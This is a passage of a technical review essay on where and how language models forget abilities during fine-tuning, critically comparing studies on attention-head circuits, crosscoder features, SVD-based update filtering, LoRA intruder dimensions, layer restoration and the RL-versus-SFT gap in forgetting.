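Taken at face value, this is spread damage. SFT removed about 143 heads from the circuit, and the missing heads came from all 36 layers, with more from the middle and late ones. (A separate chart of retention during training ends at 59.0% for SFT and 72.5% for RL, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

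Those percentages are hard to interpret, as the table's last row (which isn't in the paper) shows. The base circuit contains more than half of the model's heads, so even unrelated selections of heads would overlap with it a lot. A random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the base circuit on average. SFT kept only about 18 more heads than expected by chance, and RL about 49 more than its own chance level.

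SFT may have reorganised the circuit almost completely, or the mask search may pick different heads each time because many of them are interchangeable. Running the search twice on the unchanged base model would help distinguish these explanations, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report a repeated run. If two runs shared only 70% of their heads, 68% retention after RL would mean that almost nothing had changed.

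They also tested whether fine-tuning changed the most important heads more. They measured a head's importance by how far the log probability of the answer fell when they disrupted the head, then compared this with the change in its mask value, *m*(fine-tuned) − *m*(base). The correlation was −0.125 after SFT and 0.022 after RL, so a head's importance in the base model barely predicted how its mask value would change.

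That result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, it uses the signed change in each head, so the correlation could be near zero even if half of the important heads gained a lot and the other half lost a lot. Comparing necessity with the *size* of the change would have avoided this. Second, the SFT comparison may have left out every head that dropped out of the circuit, and those heads matter most here. The SFT correlation has a p-value of 0.12, which fits a sample of about 155 heads, and SFT kept about 154 of the 297 heads in the base circuit. With all 297, the same correlation would have had a p-value of about 0.03.

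A bigger problem is that Rojas Nunez and colleagues tested for forgetting on abilities such as common sense and code, but looked for circuits on chemistry questions. Fine-tuning was supposed to change how the model answers science questions, so a head could leave the chemistry circuit because the model had found a better way to do chemistry, with no effect on its common sense. They report more forgetting after SFT than after RL but don't publish the benchmark scores, so readers can't compare the size of the loss with the number of heads that changed.

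The training order also complicates the comparison between SFT and RL. RL started from the SFT model, so its higher retention might mean that it restored heads SFT had displaced, as correct training did in GPT-2, rather than preserved them. Yet the chart of retention during training shows both methods starting from the intact base circuit. Training a separate model with each method from the same base would give a clearer answer. The study also covers only the attention heads of one model, so it would miss any damage in the MLP layers, where Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning corrupts stored facts.

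### Heads can change jobs without a loss

Even if we were sure that a head had left a circuit, the model might not have lost anything. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the pretraining of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, which have public checkpoints from the first step to the last. They looked for the circuits used in the name task, the later-year task and two tests of grammar.

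In the 160-million-weight model, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences, such as following "11" with "12", lost that role, and a head in the last layer took over. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable throughout.

The steps of the computation stayed stable too. For the name task, Tigges and colleagues disabled one kind of head at a time and measured

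importance = (effect of disabling these heads) / (effect of disabling all heads that could do this step).

Name movers and copy suppression heads (which lower the logits of repeated names) together accounted for more than 70% of the last step. Scores for the earlier steps were generally above 50%, and none of the scores shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

So counting the surviving heads can exaggerate forgetting or miss it. After GPT-2 was trained on the repeated name, its name movers were still among the most important heads for the task, but they promoted the wrong name. A list of heads would have shown much of the circuit intact, even though the model now got the task badly wrong.

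Pythia's heads changed while the model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of general text, which continued to train it on every task. If a head loses its role during fine-tuning on legal contracts, for example, the data may not train another head to take over. Replacement could therefore be less common in fine-tuning, especially for abilities that the new data never uses. Tigges and colleagues also found that circuits changed less in larger models, although some shifted considerably even late in training.

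A more direct test would start with an ability that fine-tuning has accidentally damaged. Researchers could find its circuit in the base model, run only those heads in the fine-tuned model, as Prakash and colleagues did, and then restore the heads one step of the circuit at a time. If restoring, say, the name movers recovered most of the loss but restoring the S-inhibition heads did not, the fault would be in the name-mover step, even if many heads had changed.

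### Are old features overwritten?

Heads and neurons may be the wrong units for this question, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers instead look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that each correspond to one recognisable pattern, such as French text or a request for a joke. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions because their directions can overlap slightly. Fine-tuning might overwrite an old feature, or add a new one and leave the old one unchanged.

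The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries, called latents, in a large dictionary of directions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies a dictionary trained on the chat model Gemma 3 1B to versions of that model fine-tuned on four tasks. Because the dictionary stays fixed, any change in a latent's activity must come from the model. But a fixed dictionary has no entry for a new feature, and it may measure an old feature incorrectly if that feature's direction has rotated.

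A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. Each latent *j* has a single strength *f*ⱼ on a given piece of text but a separate direction in each model:

*h*(base) ≈ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(base) and *h*(ft) ≈ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ(ft),

plus a constant for each model. The lengths of the two directions show which model uses the latent:

score = ½ [1 + (‖*d*(ft)‖ − ‖*d*(base)‖) / max(‖*d*(ft)‖, ‖*d*(base)‖)].

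A score near 0 means only the base model uses the feature, a score near 1 means only the fine-tuned model does, and 0.5 means both use it equally. We would expect many scores near 0 if fine-tuning had overwritten many old features, and scores near 0.5 and 1 if it had mostly added new ones.

Those scores can be misleading, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found with Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The original crosscoder encourages short dictionary entries by adding this penalty to its training loss:

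penalty = Σⱼ *f*ⱼ (‖*d*ⱼ(base)‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ(ft)‖).

Suppose both models represent jokes in the same way, with a strength of 2 and a direction of length 1. The penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 for one shared latent and 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 for two separate latents, one for each model. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared version, and the split version looks like one feature lost and another gained. The penalty can also shrink a feature's direction to zero in a model where the feature is only weaker. Minder and colleagues studied this for features that seemed new, but the penalty applies equally to both models, so a weakened old feature could look erased for the same reason.

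In 109 pairs of latents, one seemed to belong only to the base model and the other only to the chat model, although their directions were nearly identical. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents mostly responded to different text. In those cases, the models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts, which fits Nanda's guess that fine-tuning mostly rewires what is already there.

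Minder and colleagues solve this by limiting the number of latents the crosscoder can use, keeping only the strongest ones in each batch of text. The two joke latents would then use up two of the limited places, instead of the one a shared latent needs. With this change, most of the latents that seemed specific to the chat model were in fact specific to it. They included latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and several kinds of refusal.

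To test whether the latents affected behaviour, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the whole dictionary removed 78% of the KL divergence from the real chat model near the start of an answer, and 59% over full answers. But over full answers, adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct removed slightly more. A large part of what chat training changed was therefore missing from the list of features.

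A missing latent is weak evidence in other models too. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) searched ten narrowly fine-tuned models for a latent behind the behaviour they had learned. The improved crosscoder that Minder and colleagues recommend found one in only four or five of them, depending on its settings. A version designed to focus on the differences between the original and fine-tuned models found one in all ten.

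These studies mostly look for what fine-tuning added. Minder and colleagues left the latents specific to the base model largely unexplored, and they point out that a crosscoder can't tell a new feature from an old one that now responds to different text. So these studies don't settle whether chat training overwrites old features.

### Features that fade

The most direct study of old features is *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026). It trained a small vision transformer on five image tasks in turn, each with two kinds of picture, and used a crosscoder to follow the model's features from task to task.

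They distinguish three ways to lose a feature. Its direction can rotate towards other features, so that they interfere with each other. It can fade, meaning that its direction gets shorter. Or the feature can stay intact while later layers no longer read it correctly. The first two can reduce a feature's capacity, which measures how cleanly the model represents it:

*C*ᵢ = (*φ*ᵢ · *φ*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*φ*ᵢ · *φ*ⱼ)²,

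where *φ*ᵢ is the feature's direction, including its length. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. If two features have length 1 and an angle of 60° between them, each has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If one then fades to half its length, its capacity drops to 0.5, even though its direction hasn't changed.

In the vision model, accuracy on old tasks fell, but the most important features for those tasks were still active and didn't overlap much more than before. The main change was that they had become weaker. To check whether later layers were using these features incorrectly, Masip and colleagues used a formula to calculate new output layers from the features' current directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but helped only marginally on the others, so they conclude that the weakening was the main cause. Trained output layers might have recovered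 more accuracy, however.

The fading of old features is partly concentrated and partly spread out. The model kept its old features but represented them more weakly, while new tasks took up more of the space. Features in earlier layers gained capacity during the same training, so the loss wasn't uniform across the network.

A simplified mathematical model in the same paper suggests which features are at risk. A feature that is inactive throughout the new task gets no gradient, so it stays the same unless the training method also shrinks all weights. A feature that is active but useless for the new task can change a lot, because nothing in the training preserves it. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that absent tokens are vulnerable, because training keeps pushing those tokens' logits down, while inactive features get no gradient.

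Masip and colleagues call their vision results preliminary. The model learned only ten kinds of picture, and they tracked the top five features per task. Features also overlapped more when a single output layer had to classify pictures from all the tasks. A language model with many thousands of features could behave differently.

### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning also changes activations on text unrelated to the new data. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues showed this in 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). Each model had learned something narrow, such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a game in which it must keep a word secret.

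In one study, researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and calculated the average difference in the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these differences into words. For one model trained on false baking facts, the top results included "Culinary". When they added the difference to that model's activations while it wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model produced text about cake.

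The traces were clear enough for another AI system to identify what a model had learned. An agent based on GPT-5 with this information and five prompts identified at least the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent without the information did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Such a trace shows only that activations have changed, not where the model has forgotten something, even though it appears on the kind of text where we look for forgetting. If the change doesn't affect what later layers compute, the model may predict web text just as well as before. The trace also describes the new material. We can tell from the word "Culinary" that a model has learned about cooking, but not whether it has become worse at French or long division.

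A model can also forget without leaving a readable trace. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, yet all the chat models that Yang tested predicted web text worse than their base models. Mixing ordinary text into the narrow training data also removed most of the trace, but that alone doesn't show that it prevented an equal share of the forgetting.

To find out whether the trace itself did any harm, they removed it. If *P* projects an activation onto the direction of the average difference, the repaired activation is

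*h*(repaired) = *P* *h*(base) + (1 − *P*) *h*(ft).

This repair restores the base model's value along one direction and leaves everything else fine-tuned. The researchers applied it at every token in models fine-tuned on false facts. In all three model families tested, it made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its new data. It also made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting general web text, while similar replacements along control directions had almost no effect. In Gemma, the loss on web text rose slightly, about as much as with the control directions. The researchers suspect that the base and fine-tuned Gemma models differed so much that replacing any part of an activation did some harm.

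In Qwen and Llama, then, a single direction accounted for some of the damage to general text prediction. Minder and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Every training document was about the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time, even on text where it was irrelevant. They report how much the repair changed the loss, but not how much of the gap to the base model it closed, so the direction could account for most of the forgetting in these models or only a small part.

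## Is the damage carried by a few weight changes or by many small ones?

Fine-tuning changes only a model's weights, so every weakened attention head or feature must come from the weight update. Copying an activation from the base model can repair the effect without showing which weight changes caused it. To find the cause, researchers undo part of the update and test the model again. The results depend on how they divide the update into parts.

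### Entries, directions and layers

Suppose fine-tuning adds this update to a tiny weight matrix, where the semicolon separates the rows:

Δ = [2.1  1.9; 1.9  2.1].

All four entries changed by a similar amount, so the update looks spread out. The singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a sum of simpler ones, gives a different impression:

[2.1  1.9; 1.9  2.1] = [2  2; 2  2] + [0.1  −0.1; −0.1  0.1].

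In general, the SVD writes an update as

Δ = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along *v*, multiplies it by the singular value *σ*, and adds the result to the output along *u*. In the example, the singular values are 4 and 0.2. The input (1, 1) changes the output by (4, 4), while (1, −1) changes it by (0.2, −0.2). I will call each term a direction, large or small according to its singular value. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the update's squared entries, here 16.04, so the large direction makes up 99.8% of the update's squared size.

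The small direction may damage an old ability more than the large one does if that ability depends on inputs that point strongly along (1, −1).

An update can be concentrated in a few entries, a few directions or a few layers without being concentrated in the other two ways. For example, a LoRA update has few directions per matrix but can alter every entry in every layer. Conversely, adding 1 to each diagonal entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix changes only 0.1% of the entries, but the change is spread equally across 1,000 directions.

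Some of the evidence that a few weights matter most concerns newly learned skills. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Panigrahi and colleagues in which grafting about 0.01% of a fine-tuned model's weights onto the base model gave it more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the new task. But Abro and Tahir argue against selecting individual weights to repair, because useful and harmful changes are mixed together at every size and position.

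### Removing the small directions

Abro and Tahir treat the update to each weight matrix as a signal plus noise. The signal is a few large directions that help with the new task. The noise builds up because each training step uses a small random batch of examples, and nothing in the training removes it. They propose that much of the forgetting comes from this noise. This is plausible because noise also seemed to cause the slow decay of unused abilities in the artificial-grammar experiments by Luo, Lee and colleagues.

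To separate the two, they use a threshold that Matan Gavish and David Donoho derived in 2014. If a square matrix with *n* rows contains only independent random entries with standard deviation *s*, its largest singular value is about 2*s*√*n* and its median is about 0.81*s*√*n*. Gavish and Donoho showed that the best cut-off for recovering a signal from such noise is slightly above that maximum:

threshold = 2.31 *s*√*n* ≈ 2.86 × median singular value.

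The median is a convenient guide to the noise because a few large directions hardly affect it. The multiplier differs for matrices that aren't square. The filter deletes every direction below the threshold and adds the rest of the update to the base weights. In one MLP matrix from Llama 3.2 3B, it kept 30 of 3,072 directions.

Directions with small singular values can still make up most of an update when added together. If an update has one singular value of 4 and 3,000 singular values of 0.1, the threshold is 0.286 and the filter keeps only the largest direction. But the squares of the small values add up to 30, compared with 16 for the large one.

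Abro and Tahir fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on each of seven tasks, including medical exam questions and pronoun puzzles. They tested each of the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three percentage points, 55 rose by at least three and 41 changed by less. Thirteen of the 14 models got worse on at least one benchmark.

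They compared the filter with interpolation, which moves every weight halfway back to its base value, and with the forgetting-aware pruning mentioned earlier, which here restored 90% of the individual entries.

| Repair | Damage healed | Incidental gains kept | Target-task score, as a share of the fine-tuned model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing small directions | 80.9% ± 5.0 | 73.1% ± 2.5 | 97.3% |
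| Interpolation | 76.3% ± 4.4 | 55.8% ± 2.7 | 97.5% |
| Forgetting-aware pruning | 86.9% ± 4.4 | −6.2% ± 3.9 | 77.8% |

The first column is the average recovery fraction for the 30 damaged results, and the second is the corresponding average for the 55 improved results. The last column overstates how well the repairs worked, because the base models would already average 78% on it. Pruning therefore undid essentially everything the models had learned. The other two repairs kept about 88% of the target-task gain.

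The filter also restored some safety behaviour. Training on pronoun puzzles had lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 88% to 75.5%, and the filter raised it to 84%.

The filter and interpolation differ most clearly in their effect on the incidental gains, which may not be new abilities. Qwen's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, rose from 51% to between 85% and 88% after each of the seven tasks. Medical questions and pronoun puzzles are unlikely to have taught it the same amount of common sense. It more likely learned to answer short questions in the expected form. After training on pronoun puzzles, the filter kept the HellaSwag score at 85%, while interpolation lowered it to 60%. The large directions therefore seem to hold much of this habit.

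### Was the damage in the small directions?

The filter's success is weaker evidence about where the damage was, because interpolation restored almost as much of the lost capability while shrinking large and small directions equally. The difference between the two methods' recovery is within the error margins.

Interpolation also shows that the percentage healed by removing any substantial part of an update can exceed that part's share of the damage. Halving the update heals 76% of the damage, but it would heal only 50% if damage were proportional to the update's size. This is probably because pretraining leaves the base model near a minimum of the loss on its original text. Around a minimum, loss rises roughly with the square of the distance, so halving the distance leaves a quarter of the damage and heals 75%. Benchmark accuracy may not follow this rule exactly.

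In the two cases for which Abro and Tahir give the figure, the filter left the update with only 31% and 19% of its original length. The small directions it removed therefore made up about 90% and 97% of the update's squared length. We should expect removing that much of the update to repair most of the damage.

The comparison is fairer when each method removes the same amount of the update, so Abro and Tahir adjusted the filter to leave about half the update's length, as interpolation does. If the harm were mainly in the small directions, the filter should then restore more of the lost capability than interpolation does.

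For Qwen after training on pronoun puzzles, it recovered less, about 52% of the loss on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, compared with 80% for interpolation. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both recovered over 90% of the loss.

For Llama after medical training, the filter did better on GSM8K, with 72.8% against 71.1%. That 1.7-point difference is small, since repeated tests can vary by about one point. In the main results, the same kind of training lowered Llama's GSM8K score by only 1.6 points, too little to count as damage.

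The results for drops of different sizes also favour interpolation where the damage was worst.

| Original drop, in percentage points | Number of results | Healed by removing small directions | Healed by interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–10 | 19 | 74.6% | 65.1% |
| 10–20 | 7 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 20–40 | 3 | 86.3% | 98.1% |
| Over 40 | 1 | 87.6% | 92.3% |

The filter's overall lead comes entirely from the mildest cases, which are also the noisiest. If a score fell by three points, random variation of one point changes the healed share by 33 percentage points. The three severe cases and the one extreme case are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the large directions cause some of the damage.

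The large directions can't fully explain the damage either. In the most extreme case, Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after medical training. Removing the small directions while keeping the large ones brought it back to 81.6%. The reverse test would be to remove the large directions and keep the small ones. If the small directions are enough to cause the damage, the score should stay very low.

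It is also uncertain whether the small directions are noise. In the Llama matrix, the removed singular values closely matched those of a random matrix, with a fit of 94%. But singular values measure only how large an update is in each direction, so two updates can have the same singular values even if one points in random directions and the other in directions that matter for a task.

### The large intruders in LoRA

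Under LoRA, some of the forgetting comes from a few large directions. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. They applied the SVD to the base weights and the fine-tuned weights separately, rather than to their difference, and looked for directions in the fine-tuned weights unlike any in the base weights.

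They call these intruder dimensions. The test compares a fine-tuned direction *y* with every base direction *x*ᵢ:

maxᵢ cos(*y*, *x*ᵢ) < *ε*,

where *ε* is a chosen limit on similarity. A new direction can be very different from all the old ones even when the old ones already span the whole space. With 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with each of them can be as low as 1/64.

LoRA models had many intruders among the ten largest directions in each matrix, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. The low rank of the LoRA update seems to be part of the cause. For a Llama 2 7B model trained on maths, the intruders disappeared when the rank was raised to 2,048. (They remained even at high ranks when the researchers used a different scaling of the update.)

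In the small language model RoBERTa, the number of intruders had a correlation of 0.97 with forgetting across training runs and stages. Higher learning rates increased both, so the correlation doesn't show that intruders cause forgetting. To test that, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the largest intruder in each matrix:

*W*(repaired) = *W*(fine-tuned) − (1 − *λ*) *σuv*ᵀ.

A *λ* of 1 changes nothing, and a *λ* of 0 removes the intruder. The loss was then measured on text chosen to resemble the pretraining data. These are the results for Llama 2 7B with *λ* = 0.3.

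| New data | LoRA rank | Forgetting undone | Change in target-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 16 | 46.5% | −15.0% |
| Maths | 64 | 29.1% | −5.8% |
| Maths | 256 | 33.3% | −0.1% |
| Code | 16 | 37.5% | −1.6% |
| Code | 64 | 12.7% | −5.0% |
| Code | 256 | 12.8% | −4.3% |

Shrinking one intruder direction per matrix undid 13% to 47% of the forgetting, which is a notable degree of concentration. Shrinking original directions of similar size made forgetting worse, so the improvement didn't come from smaller weights in general. The paper's summary describes the forgetting as "vastly localized" to the intruders, which is too strong for these models because more than half of the forgetting remained in every case.

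Removing the intruders completely might not help much more. In one RoBERTa model, shrinking them to 30% of their original size undid 14.5% of the forgetting, but shrinking them to 10% undid only 13.3%. This is probably because an intruder is a direction of the whole fine-tuned matrix, so it can include some of the original weights as well as the update.

### Does the training method explain the difference?

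The two studies can both be right because LoRA leaves almost nothing for Abro and Tahir's filter to remove. A rank-16 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has at most 16 nonzero singular values. The median singular value is therefore zero, which makes the threshold zero, so the filter keeps the whole update. Any damage LoRA does must come from the directions that correspond to those 16 values.

Full fine-tuning can change thousands of directions slightly, and Shuttleworth and colleagues found few intruders there. The largest directions in its update could still be harmful, because a count of intruders can miss them. A direction isn't counted if it lines up with one the base model already had. It also isn't counted if it is large within the update but too small, compared with the original weights, to be among the ten largest directions of the fine-tuned matrix.

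The studies also measure forgetting differently, one by benchmark scores and the other by loss on text. A direct comparison would train the same base model on the same data with both methods, then remove the large and small directions of each update separately. Measuring the loss on the same original text each time would show whether the training method accounts for the difference.

Other work on full fine-tuning links forgetting to rotations in the weights instead. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained Llama and Qwen models on a card game in which a jack, queen or king counts as 10, then tested them with those cards worth 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy under the changed rules rose early in training and later fell. The fall coincided with rotations of the weight matrices' singular vectors, while the singular values barely changed.

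However, rotation can be a misleading measure of change. Suppose a weight matrix is [1.01  0; 0  1.00] and the update is [0  0.01; 0.01  0]. No output changes by more than about 1%, but the singular vectors rotate by 32° because their singular values were almost equal. A large rotation of singular vectors with nearly equal singular values may therefore have little effect on what the model does.

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft by some of the same researchers, reports that restoring the directions with the largest 20% of singular values, or those in the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70% to 80% of performance under the changed rules. If this means 70% to 80% of the best score, the result isn't impressive, because Qwen still had about 87% of its best score before any repair. The game also mainly tests how well the models apply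 what they learned in fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence about forgetting on the original distribution.

### Restoring whole parts of the network

A researcher can also restore the weights of one type of layer, or of a few neighbouring layers, without deciding which directions are harmful. Abro and Tahir similarly applied their filter to only some of the matrices. This table shows the results for Qwen after training on pronoun puzzles.

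| Parts filtered | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | Length of update kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 57.1% | 63.1% | 100% |
| Attention only | 58.5% | 55.3% | 97% |
| MLP layers only | 89.2% | 72.6% | 63% |
| All | 87.7% | 73.9% | 31% |
| Base model, for comparison | 93.0% | 86.4% | – |

Filtering the MLP layers alone produced nearly all of the repair. This doesn't show that the attention changes were harmless, because the filter removed far less of them. It kept 97% of their length, so it removed only about 6% or 7% of their squared size, compared with 60% for the MLP changes. In Llama, where the damage was mild, the choice of which layers to filter made little difference.

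In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) restored whole blocks of neighbouring layers to try to reverse a common side effect of chat training, in which a model gives much the same answer every time. For example, a pretrained model asked many times to name a national park will usually mention more parks than its chat version.

They chose the blocks by testing how well models could produce a random digit or letter from a given range. Among the blocks that kept at least 90% of the chat model's ability to stay within the range, they picked the one that gave the most varied answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, this block was six of the 32 layers, starting just over a third of the way through the network. For Gemma 2 9B, it was 11 of the 42 layers, starting slightly later.

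On open-ended questions with many right answers, the restored models for Llama, Qwen and Gemma gave on average 170% more distinct correct answers than the chat models, while the share of answers that were correct fell by 1.8%. Restoring the same number of layers at the start of the network had little effect, and restoring the last layers either had little effect or reduced accuracy. In creative writing, restoring the chosen blocks increased variety by 42.5% and lowered quality by 2.1%, whereas interpolating all the weights increased variety by 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%.

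Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 7B are inconsistent. They give the chosen block as layers 12 to 27. The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0, so these are the last 16 layers, which they also describe as a control that did much worse. At least one of the two blocks must be misreported.

For Llama and Gemma, the experiment suggests that the loss of variety depends heavily on the middle layers. It doesn't show that lost knowledge or skills are in the same place. The restored models also solved more maths problems when given several attempts, but Zhang and colleagues had selected problems where the *chat* model's most likely answer was wrong. This selection gives any altered model an advantage, because its mistakes may fall on different problems.

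A more direct test of forgetting would restore one layer at a time to its weights from before fine-tuning and measure the loss on original text. For a 32-layer model, this takes only 32 runs, plus more for groups of layers whose changes depend on each other.

### Where a change is written and where it shows

Restoring weights can distinguish a component that fine-tuning damaged from a later one that only receives bad input. Suppose a damaged neuron in layer 3 no longer provides information that a head in layer 20 uses. Patching the head's activation from the base model repairs the prediction. Restoring the head's old weights doesn't, because its input is still wrong, but restoring the neuron's old weights repairs both the neuron and the head.

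Sun and colleagues apply this idea in the opposite direction, copying weights from an instruction-tuned model into its base model. They copy one component's weights at a time and run the base model on the same prompt. For a neuron, they copy the weights that determine when it responds and what it writes to the residual stream. For a head, they copy only the query and output weights, because several heads often share the key and value weights.

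They measure success by an internal signal, not by the quality of the model's answers. To find the signal for an instruction such as "write in capital letters", they run the instruction-tuned model with and without the instruction and average the difference between its internal vectors. Their score, a recovery fraction, measures how closely a model's vector lines up with that average difference.

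For the capital-letters task in Llama 3.2 3B, activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in early layers. Disabling the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them recovered little of it, much less than restoring the early neurons did. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons contain much of the learned change, and the heads gather and pass on its effects.

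The researchers checked this by tracing which neurons supplied the 20 most important heads. On average, the neurons traced from each head overlapped by 35% with those that weight patching had found, and by 54% for the best-matching head. These figures cover six instructions, chosen because the internal signal was strong enough to measure. The early neurons also worked as a group. Performance collapsed only after the researchers had disabled enough of them, so testing neurons individually could understate their importance.

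These results all concern behaviour that fine-tuning added. To study forgetting, a researcher would put base weights into the *fine-tuned* model and measure how much its performance on original text recovers. Computing time is a serious obstacle to doing this for individual neurons. Testing every neuron took Sun and colleagues about 25 hours for the 3-billion-weight model and 20 days for one with 13 billion, using three consumer graphics cards.

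They therefore also use an estimate that takes seconds. Adapted to forgetting, it would be

damage from a component ≈ Σ (weight update × gradient of the loss on original text),

with the sum over that component's weights. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the estimate found 80% of the 1,000 most important neurons in the smaller model but only 49% in the larger one.

The estimate of forgetting also depends on whether it uses gradients from the base model or the fine-tuned model. If the base model is near a minimum of the loss, its gradients are close to zero and the estimate would miss most of the damage. Gradients from the fine-tuned model would overstate the total damage about twofold if the loss rises with the square of the distance from the base model. The estimate would be useful for choosing which neurons to test, but not for determining how much of the damage each one caused.

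## What makes the damage wider or narrower?

Most research on the causes of forgetting reports an average over several benchmarks or a whole text collection. Such an average can show that a change in training reduces forgetting, but not whether the remaining loss affects more abilities and components or fewer. The main exceptions are experiments that vary how the base model learned its tasks or which of its parts fine-tuning is allowed to change.

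### RL and SFT

RL seems to cause much less forgetting than SFT for the same gain on the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods, with the same prompts, to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Cautious training settings can reduce forgetting just because the model learns less, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. As the new-task score rose, the old scores barely moved with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply after training on maths.

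Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL caused less forgetting than SFT in four Llama and Qwen models. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU questions, SFT on a larger model's answers raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. RL raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points and left the average almost unchanged.

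The main reason RL causes less forgetting than SFT seems to be that it trains a model on answers the model has just generated. RL usually also penalises wrong answers, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that a version without those penalties retained old abilities about as well. An offline method that did use wrong answers, taken from another model, behaved like SFT. Chen and colleagues removed the usual KL penalty from RL and saw little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. When they used SFT on the model's own correct answers, generating the answers once before training still led to severe forgetting, but generating new ones at the start of each pass through the data mostly prevented it.

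The source of the training answers matters. Suppose a question has four acceptable answers, A to D, and the SFT data always uses D.

| Answer | Base model | Ideal result of RL | Ideal result of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| B | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| C | 15% | 18.75% | 0% |
| D | 5% | 6.25% | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| KL(fine-tuned ‖ base) | – | 0.22 nats | 3.00 nats |

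The RL-trained and SFT-trained models both always answer correctly, but SFT has moved its model much further from the base model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. SFT trains the model to match its examples, even if they are far from what the base model would write.

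These comparisons measure only the amount of forgetting, and the average can be low even when the loss is concentrated. In CapTrack, for example, RL caused little forgetting overall but made Llama noticeably worse at following instructions.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that how much a model forgets depends on KL(base ‖ fine-tuned), measured on prompts from the *new* task. If so, a developer could monitor forgetting without any of the original data.

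The most thorough test of the idea used a small network that recognised clothes and sorted digits into even and odd. The network answered the even-or-odd task by naming a digit, and any digit of the correct parity counted, so there were many ways to succeed. The test measured how much the network forgot about clothes after fine-tuning on the digits alone. With about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, a quadratic curve based on KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an *R*² of 0.96). KL in the other direction, the one in the table above, accounted for 93%. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and the size of the activation changes for 52% to 55%.

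SFT on the correct labels calculated to move the network least caused even less forgetting than RL. This is good evidence that the distribution a model learns matters more than the algorithm. The fit was weaker in the language models, with an *R*² of 0.71.

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting (*R*² = 0.27), but they pooled three tasks on which KL has very different scales. After SFT, it ranged from 25 to 61 for instruction following and from 797 to 1,255 for an arithmetic puzzle. When calculated separately for each task from their published figures, the correlation is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two. Each of these correlations is based on six models, and much of it comes from the large gap between RL and SFT. Among the SFT models, higher KL less reliably means more forgetting. Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points with a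 KL of 39 after training on its own MMLU answers, but 28.9 points with a KL of 48 after training on another model's.

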